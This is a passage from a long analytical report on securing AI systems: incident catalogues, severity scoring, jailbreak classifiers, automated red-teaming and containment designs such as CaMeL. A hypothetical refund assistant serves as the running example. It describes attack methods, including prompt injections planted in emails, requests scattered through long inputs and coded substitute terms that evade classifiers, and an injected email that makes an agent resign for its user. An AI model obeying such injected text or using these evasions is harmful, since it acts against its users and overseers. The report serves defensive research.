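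Once several incidents are recorded in the same form, an analyst can compare them. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that attackers depend on "chokepoints", because a defence at one of them may stop several attacks. For OpenClaw, the common techniques included prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. The OpenClaw case is probably the best evidence for separate records, because someone who followed only CVEs would have seen the one-click flaw and installed the fix, which would not have protected them from poisoned skills.

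The investigation is less clear about what was new. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but also says that all the techniques were fairly mature because people had demonstrated or used them elsewhere. The maturity labels describe a technique's general history rather than its use in this case. For example, MITRE labels the supply-chain compromise of AI software "realized", although the poisoned skill was only a demonstration.

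### Databases of flaws and incidents

The AI Vulnerability Database, an open, community-run project, comes closer to listing every model that a technique affects than ATLAS, which doesn't try to. Its reports record examples of a failure in a particular model, dataset or system, and its vulnerability entries describe the more general failure that those examples point to. It covers ethical and performance failures as well as security ones, so its scope is wider than CVE's.

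The AI Incident Database records harm, or near harm, that AI systems have caused in the real world. If Marlow's tester tricks the assistant into paying a refund in a trial, the tester has found a flaw, which would become an incident if a fraudster used it and Marlow lost money. An incident record can show that a danger is real, but it often depends on press coverage, and reporters seldom learn which model or filter failed.

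Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, tried to measure what the catalogues leave out. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS didn't cover, including theft of commercial models through their APIs and leakage of memorised training data. This supports the claim that records are incomplete, though perhaps less strongly than it first appears. ATLAS already had a general technique for extracting a model through queries, so some of the gaps may be missing examples of techniques it already listed. Some threats described in research papers may also never occur outside a laboratory.

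### Scoring the same flaw twice

Supporters of this view also want new severity scores. A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, the attacker whose email makes Marlow's assistant issue an unwarranted refund can send it over the internet (scored 0.85 in CVSS 3.1) and needs no special conditions (0.77) or account (0.85), but a clerk has to set the assistant to work (0.62). Marlow might rate the damage to integrity as low (0.22), since the assistant can't refund more than £200 without approval.

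Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

The total is 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3, a medium score. The calculation leaves out the attack's success rate. An email that works nine times in ten gets the same score as one that works once in a hundred, unless the scorer rates the second attack as high complexity, which lowers its score to 3.1. The base score also leaves out how many emails the assistant handles without a person reading them and whether it would retain the attacker's instruction the next day.

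OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing an alternative called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It is meant to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, published by Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, argues that a flaw with a moderate CVSS score can become far worse once an agent can act on it and pass the results to other agents. AIVSS therefore adds an agentic risk score covering properties such as autonomy and memory.

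How a scheme combines the two scores matters a good deal. Early drafts of AIVSS averaged them and applied a multiplier for the level of threat. Suppose Marlow gives its assistant an agentic score of 6 out of 10 and leaves the multiplier at 1. The refund flaw rises from 4.3 to 5.15, but EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored at 9.3, would fall to 7.65 with the same agentic score. Averaging lowers the score of any flaw whose CVSS score is higher than its agentic score, which is odd in a method meant to show how agents make flaws worse.

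AIVSS still has part of the problem it is meant to solve. According to the security company Spektion, an AIVSS score starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score of a published CVE. The refund flaw has no CVE, so Marlow would have to work out its own base score, and another company might reach a different one.

### Which channels are running

ATLAS has the clearest signs of use. Cunningham and Dotter report that sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed to its latest phase of work, which produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. They also report that the catalogue now has monthly releases. MITRE also runs a database where organisations can share AI incidents. None of this shows how many security teams change their defences because of an entry. The flaw and incident databases are also open to anyone, but AIVSS is still a draft.

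The US government's main existing channel is voluntary. In a January 2025 playbook, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) explains how companies in its public-private partnership can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency will do with it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more specialised body, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking have centres like this, where members warn one another about attacks, but this would be the first to cover a technology. In February 2026 a CISA official said a draft memo was going through government and there was no timetable, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre doesn't appear to have opened since.

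The planned centre's prospects look uncertain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in March that the administration's plans depend heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats. By mid-November the law was close to expiring, while a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) reports that CISA, one of the agencies behind the centre, has been absent from public discussion of that task force.

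### Duplicates, dead ends and help for attackers

Some of the people who would have to use these channels think there are already enough. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, argues for using the existing centres instead of creating one for AI. The catalogues also overlap. ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), so an analyst may now find related attacks in both of MITRE's catalogues.

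One response is to add the new kinds of record to the existing system. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that poisoned datasets and backdoored models fall outside the traditional scope of CVE, but that building on CVE is the quickest way to get new standards accepted. The current CVE rules already partly allow this, since they permit identifiers for maliciously modified products. Cattell and Ghosh note that the CWE list also grew out of several separate efforts, which its organisers brought together over some years. Duplication in a young field may therefore be temporary, but for now a company like Marlow has to check several places.

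NVIDIA's objection, that a record is useless if it doesn't identify what to fix, is harder to answer in general. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation lists no mitigation for three of the techniques, only a note that the matter is still under investigation. But a specific record can be useful without a patch, because a customer can switch to another model or remove a tool while the developer works on the problem. Marlow might also use a success rate for a named technique on a named model to decide which of its two commercial providers gets the harder questions.

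Publication could also help attackers. With ordinary software, the supplier normally gets time to release a patch before the details come out. A flaw in model behaviour may never have a complete fix, so it is unclear when that waiting period should end. Sending the report to every affected developer also gives more people a chance to leak it, and a company that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies. ATLAS largely avoids this problem by describing how an attack works, often after other people have published it. A flaw report has to include the attack's exact wording so that engineers can reproduce the result. That is a good reason to keep the full report private and publish only a description of the technique, the models affected and the success rate.

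## The view that guardrails can be kept effective by continual testing and repair

A flaw report only helps if somebody can act on it, and people who hold the third view think the owner of a guardrail usually can. They accept that no filter stops every attack, but argue that a team can keep the attack success rate low enough for most uses by continually attacking its own filter and repairing the flaws it finds. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models in question, though both companies have published their failures.

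### How guardrails work

Refusal training is the guardrail inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so the tendency to decline becomes part of the weights. Marlow can't change this in its two commercial models.

An input classifier is a second model, usually a smaller one, that estimates how likely each request is to be harmful before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the answer. Some output classifiers work while the main model is still writing, so that users don't have to wait for the complete answer before seeing any of it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level, but it can't take back words the user has already seen.

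An agent can also have a check between the model's request for a tool and the tool itself, such as Marlow's rule on refunds above £200. This kind of check applies to the proposed action, so it works the same way however an attacker words the email.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how much some of these layers add by running a sample of real jailbreak attempts against several versions of one system. The attempts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with refusal training. An input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful. Even so, refusal training contributed very little against people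 trying to get around it.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each message a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to block the message. Suppose Marlow receives 100,000 emails a month, 100 of which contain instructions aimed at the assistant. Its filter might perform like this.

| Block emails scoring above | Attacks missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
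| 0.9 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 26 more attacks and blocks 1,900 more honest customers. At the lowest threshold, fewer than one in twenty blocked emails is an attack, because attacks are rare. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so Marlow needs a better classifier to reduce both.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another allowed at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of requests designed to reveal excessive refusals.

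Anthropic has since changed its thresholds publicly. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the filters cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and a less capable model answered the flagged requests. In August the company cut the blocks on biology by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes each false positive less disruptive, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Marlow could similarly pass flagged emails to a clerk.

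### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case for this view. The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household products.

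Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. Finally, they added ordinary harmless requests and trained the classifiers on the whole set.

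This makes the filter easier to repair. If a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to supply them. Without the permitted list, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of chemicals as dangerous. Even with the list, false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

### The first trial and the usable version

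Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version in a paid programme run through HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Anthropic told them how the system was built and let them resubmit after learning which answers had counted.

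They spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, with an uncertainty range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to, but only because a programming error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was an ordinary code flaw and could be fixed like one. Many of the best remaining reports exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

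The result is impressive, but the early version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. But the volunteers had attacked the early version, and researchers tested the usable one only against attacks prepared in advance.

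### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack the two-classifier design again and found two weaknesses. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces through a long input. They could also have the model answer in innocent-looking substitute terms, which the output classifier missed because it checked answers without the question.

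Both weaknesses came from judging the question and the answer separately. The repair was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the pair it replaced, so the researchers put a less demanding classifier in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. They then replaced this first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either does alone.

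| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

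Testers found one high-risk flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of testing, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A flaw counted as high-risk if an attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The savings in computation are beyond doubt. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found so few flaws. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 flaws in the same number of attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The trials also used different questions and protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table,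 where the paid testers had found none.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, is also for a filter that covers only a few kinds of weapon. Filters that cover more topics, as Fable 5's did when they extended to cybersecurity, may well trigger more often.

### The repair loop

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea of relying on quick repairs instead of a filter strong enough to need none. Here is how the loop of testing and repair could work at Marlow after its tester finds an email that produces an unwarranted refund.

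1. **Collect the attack.** The tester saves the email, the settings and the number of attempts and successes.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises the trick and writes many new emails that use it for other purposes. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each type of attack.
3. **Retrain the filter.** An engineer trains the classifier on the variants together with a large sample of honest emails.
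4. **Check harmless traffic.** The engineer resets the threshold so that the new filter blocks no more honest emails than the old one did. Without this step, a filter can appear to improve merely by blocking more of everything.
5. **Deploy.** The new filter can first run alongside the old one on live emails without blocking any. Anthropic tested its 2026 system this way for a month.
6. **Retest.** The tester tries fresh variants that the filter has never seen, and repeats older attacks in case the retraining has reopened a hole.

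Peng and colleagues tested this approach on six types of jailbreak and three language models, including GPT-4o, that are now well out of date. Retraining the filter using just one example of each type cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind, and more than 15-fold for variants that the researchers had deliberately altered, such as a request in a different code. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

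Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on only the one observed example, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used the full set of variants. They also tested a simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the attack. This worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on the altered ones, as one would expect of a fixed signature.

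The experiment assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. The repair loop can't start until someone notices the attack. Peng and colleagues say the method suits cases where each failure does little harm, so that there is time for a repair. They also warn that attackers who know how the loop works might design attacks to exploit it.

Anthropic went through a public cycle of attack and repair in the summer of 2026. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That was about three weeks after the model's launch on 9 June. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique Anthropic set out to block and doesn't measure how well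 the classifier blocks new ones.

### An automated attacker

OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue), has an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Any page or email the agent opens might contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model the company trained to attack this agent.

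OpenAI trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success. Before committing to an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including its step-by-step reasoning. It can then revise the draft and try again several times. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

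In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while working on this, took the instructions as genuine, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

Some of the attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the instructions it gives the model.

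This is good evidence that automated testing finds things people miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs work, because OpenAI didn't publish the attacks' success rates before and after the update. The company also concedes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It has the agent ask for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase, and advises people to keep it logged out of websites where it doesn't need an account. This advice limits the damage when an attack succeeds, which is the approach supporters of containment would put first.

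### Does each repair only fit the last attack?

Critics of this view argue that repairs never catch up with attacks, because attackers move to a new trick whenever a developer blocks the old one. They can point to plenty of evidence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken some of the most promising defences within hours of their release, and that ten years of similar research on image classifiers produced little progress. Developers built the 2026 classifiers because testers got past the 2025 design.

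Some repairs cover more than the attack that prompted them. The exchange classifier removed the weakness of judging question and answer separately, which should make a whole family of attacks harder. The retrained filters in *Rapid Response* also stopped most of the altered attacks, although researchers had chosen those alterations in advance. An adaptive attack, which someone adjusts against a particular filter until it works, is a harder test.

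The more important reply is that a guardrail doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth. Testers who found universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design needed 27 hours on average, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Elaborate disguises also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and to 32 per cent under another.

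Suppose a fraudster targeting Marlow needs 30 hours to find an email that works, and values that time at £60 an hour. The attack costs £1,800 and each refund brings in at most £200, so the fraudster needs at least nine refunds to break even. The fraudster loses money if Marlow notices and repairs the filter after five refunds, but could make up to £8,200 if the repair comes after fifty. Quick repair therefore matters at least as much as a strong filter. Marlow is worse off if the fraudster can sell the email to others, or if AI tools cut the 30 hours to one.

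The argument from cost is much weaker when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Sharma and colleagues partly defend it by pointing out that making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs good answers to all of them. If a jailbreak gives a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting one at each of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. A real attacker could ask again, and a method that worked for the first step would probably help with the second.

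Anthropic's repairs to its guardrails recently stopped being enough. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

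Supporters can point out that testing worked here, since Anthropic found the weakness and held the models back. But the pause also means that one of the companies most experienced at building these filters couldn't improve them as fast as its models became more capable. A filter that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for this year's, even without new attacks, because a successful jailbreak now gives access to more dangerous abilities. Continual repair works only if the owner is willing to withhold the product when repairs fall behind. For Marlow, that would mean switching off the refund tool until the filter passes its retest.

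## The view that model behaviour cannot be patched and must be contained

People who hold the fourth view wouldn't turn Marlow's refund tool back on just because the filter passed its retest. They expect someone to find another wording that gets through, however often Marlow retrains the filter. A security team should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model does, and limit what the model can reach when that happens.

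### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection doesn't

Suppose Marlow's website has a box where customers type a shipment number, and the site's code pastes whatever they type into a database command. A customer who adds a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, after the number can make the command return every shipment. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the number, and the database interprets that command before the program supplies the customer's text. The database can then compare the text with its shipment numbers but can't run it as a command, whatever it contains.

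In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark an email as data, train the model to favour their own instructions, or scan for attacks, but all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't inherently make. The article therefore concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns that security staff who treat it as another kind of SQL injection may choose the wrong defences. In June 2026, an OWASP researcher still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

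This argument shows that a guarantee is missing, but not how often attacks succeed. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks the missing guarantee is what matters, and in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) he calls 99 per cent detection a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent. That standard seems too strict for a £200 refund, where a fraudster needs many successes to cover the cost of the attack. It is more convincing for Marlow's customer records, since one success could expose a lot of them.

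David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". In the worst case, then, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting those tools, it may need to do the job without a language model.

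The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, gives the example of a company that lets a purchasing agent use its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action. The agencies advise giving agents the least access they need and using them only for low-risk tasks.

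### Powers that one agent should not combine

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. A stranger can then put instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them.

Marlow's assistant has the first two, because it can search the shipment database and it reads emails from anyone. It may also have a way to send data out. It only drafts replies, and a clerk sends them, but if the clerk's screen automatically loads images from web addresses in a draft, data could leave before the clerk reads it, much as it did in EchoLeak. Marlow can prevent that by blocking outside images.

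The unwarranted refund would still be possible, because it involves no stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case because it widens Willison's third item to include changing anything. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. Marlow's assistant has all three, so Marlow would have to give one up. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

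| Property removed | What the assistant could still do | What Marlow would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Look up shipments and issue refunds when a clerk asks | Reading customers' emails, which is most of the job |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Answer general questions about prices and customs forms | Shipment lookups and refunds |
| Changes and outside communication | Read emails, look up shipments, draft replies and suggest refunds | Refunds without a clerk's approval |

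Marlow gives up the least with the last option. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and an assistant that follows it could still have far more access than it needs.

David C recommends another rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While handling a customer's email, Marlow's assistant could see only that customer's shipments, and it could request a refund but not grant one. The agent framework would have to enforce this using the customer's account, because the model might accept a false claim about who wrote the email.

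### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds such limits into the agent's design. It develops Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one model has the tools and a second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text.

Suppose Marlow rebuilt its assistant this way and let it send routine updates itself. A clerk types, "Answer the latest email from Hollis Ltd, which asks where a shipment is."

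1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the shipment number, looks up the shipment and sends its status to Hollis.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to return a value of the kind the program asked for, in this case a shipment number.
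4. The number inherits the email's label as untrusted. The status that the interpreter looks up with it also gets a label from the database, saying which customer may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against Marlow's policies. One policy allows it to send a message only if the recipient may read everything in it. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

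Suppose the email also contains an instruction to refund £200. The instruction never reaches the planning model, the quarantined model can't call the refund tool, and the program has no refund step. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a competitor's shipment number, and Willison's original design would then send Hollis the competitor's delivery details. CaMeL's interpreter blocks this because the label on that record doesn't list Hollis as a reader.

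This protection depends on someone writing the right policies. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but worries about asking ordinary users to write them, because after two decades in the field he has found permission systems hard to get right.

### Tasks lost and work since

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with injections planted in the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a worse result for banking, where CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs with its policies on. CaMeL completed about twice as many with its policies off, as did the paper's own rival design. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from strict policies rather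 than from the split between two models.

Some of the lost tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents. At Marlow, the equivalent would be a clerk typing "do whatever this customer asks". No design can complete that task and also prevent the customer's text from controlling the agent's actions, unless someone first vouches for the text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program runs. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as this one:

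AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it derives from untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from a source such as a stranger's email. If a path breaks the rule, the software sends a description of that path to the planning model, which tries to write a better program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

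Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to contain, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas a tool called "send email" has a clear meaning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

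The interpreter can also have bugs. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of one class of attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, partly because some values lost their untrusted labels. A programmer can at least fix this labelling bug in the code.

### An inventory of permissions

Supporters of containment want a security team to list what each agent can do as well as which packages it contains. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. Marlow's list also needs to show who could have written the text the model reads.

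| Tool | What the model can read | Who could have written it | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | All customer emails | Anyone | Draft replies |
| Shipment database | Every customer's shipments | Staff, and customers through delivery notes | Nothing |
| Refund function | Nothing | Nobody | Payments of up to £200 each |

A package scanner would report none of the problems in this table. Attackers can get in through the delivery notes, which an email filter doesn't cover. The assistant can read every customer's shipments when it needs only one customer's. Marlow limits the size of each refund but not the total, so it can't say how much it might lose in a night. A daily cap of £1,000 would let it put a figure on that loss.

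The list needs updating when tools change. OpenAI notes that an update may let a read-only connector write data, and advises keeping the new action switched off until its owner has reviewed it. Many companies would first have to find their agents. TechInformed reports that 82 per cent of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had discovered agents they didn't know about, although Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the problem.

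### Repair by removing a power

When Marlow's tester finds an email that produces an unwarranted refund, a team that relies on filters has to retrain its filter and retest it many times. A team that relies on containment changes the refund system to reject any request without a clerk's approval. It can test the change with a few unapproved requests, since ordinary code should reject them every time. The change also covers email wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

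OpenAI similarly advises stopping the agent's work during an incident and removing "the narrowest risky capability". It also notes that stopping a task may leave a credential valid, so responders have to revoke the credential separately.

Suppliers were already making this kind of repair. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown that injections could be used to steal data, and reports that suppliers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. OpenAI now offers a setting that closes such routes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting, which restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off features such as agent mode. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June, but says most users don't need it, which is a fair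 indication of how much less useful it makes ChatGPT.

### Too many approvals

Critics object that containment often passes the decision to a person, who soon approves everything. Suppose 5 per cent of Marlow's 100,000 monthly emails lead to a suggested refund, and one in 500 of those suggestions is fraudulent. Clerks would have to review 5,000 suggestions a month to catch ten fraudulent ones, and they would probably miss some. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

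Kolluri and colleagues reply that labels can reduce the number of approvals, because the agent has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. In their AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, an older model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Their own design, which tells the planning model the policies, needed up to 2.9 times fewer. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document once instead of approving ten actions that follow from it, but any injection the user overlooks in the document then counts as trusted. The researchers assumed that people would stop any attack they were asked about, so the tests don't show whether fewer requests make people more careful.

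Marlow could avoid many approvals without a new kind of agent. The refund system could automatically refund a shipment when Marlow's own tracking data shows it was late, but only once and only to the card used to pay for it. The contents of a customer's email would then not affect the decision, and clerks would review only the unusual cases.

### Harm that needs no tool

Containment is least effective against harm that comes from the model's text itself. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a weapon, the instructions are harmful even if the model has no access to tools. Willison treats jailbreaks as a separate problem, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude them from the attacks their design is meant to stop. The developer can restrict who uses the model or withhold it altogether, but once the model is open to the public, the developer has to rely mainly on refusal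 training and classifiers.

Injected text can also mislead people even when the assistant doesn't call a tool. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer with the setting on. At Marlow, an email might make the assistant draft a reply that tells a customer to pay customs charges into a fraudster's account. Marlow could block any draft that contains bank details and insert its own details from a fixed template. But it can't write a rule like that for every false statement, so a clerk still has to read the drafts.

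## Where attackers get in: faults in AI libraries or the behaviour of models

Ordinary software enforces every limit on what Marlow's assistant can do. An attacker who can run a program on the assistant's server doesn't need to fool the model, because the server holds the keys to the mailbox and the shipment database. How Marlow's engineers should divide their limited time between libraries and model behaviour depends on which one attackers exploit and how much damage follows.

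### Model files that run code

A malicious pickle file can run code as soon as a program loads it. The file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, uses pickle to save its files by default. At Marlow, the attacker's code would have the serving engine's permissions and could copy credentials or install more software.

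PyTorch's weights_only option is meant to prevent this by letting the loader rebuild only a few harmless types of object. The project's documentation treated loading with this option as safe. But a flaw disclosed in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a crafted file run commands even with the option on. According to the original report, included in OSV's *PyTorch* advisory, developers used the option because they knew that loading without it was dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected, so even developers who had followed the documentation had to upgrade to 2.6.0.

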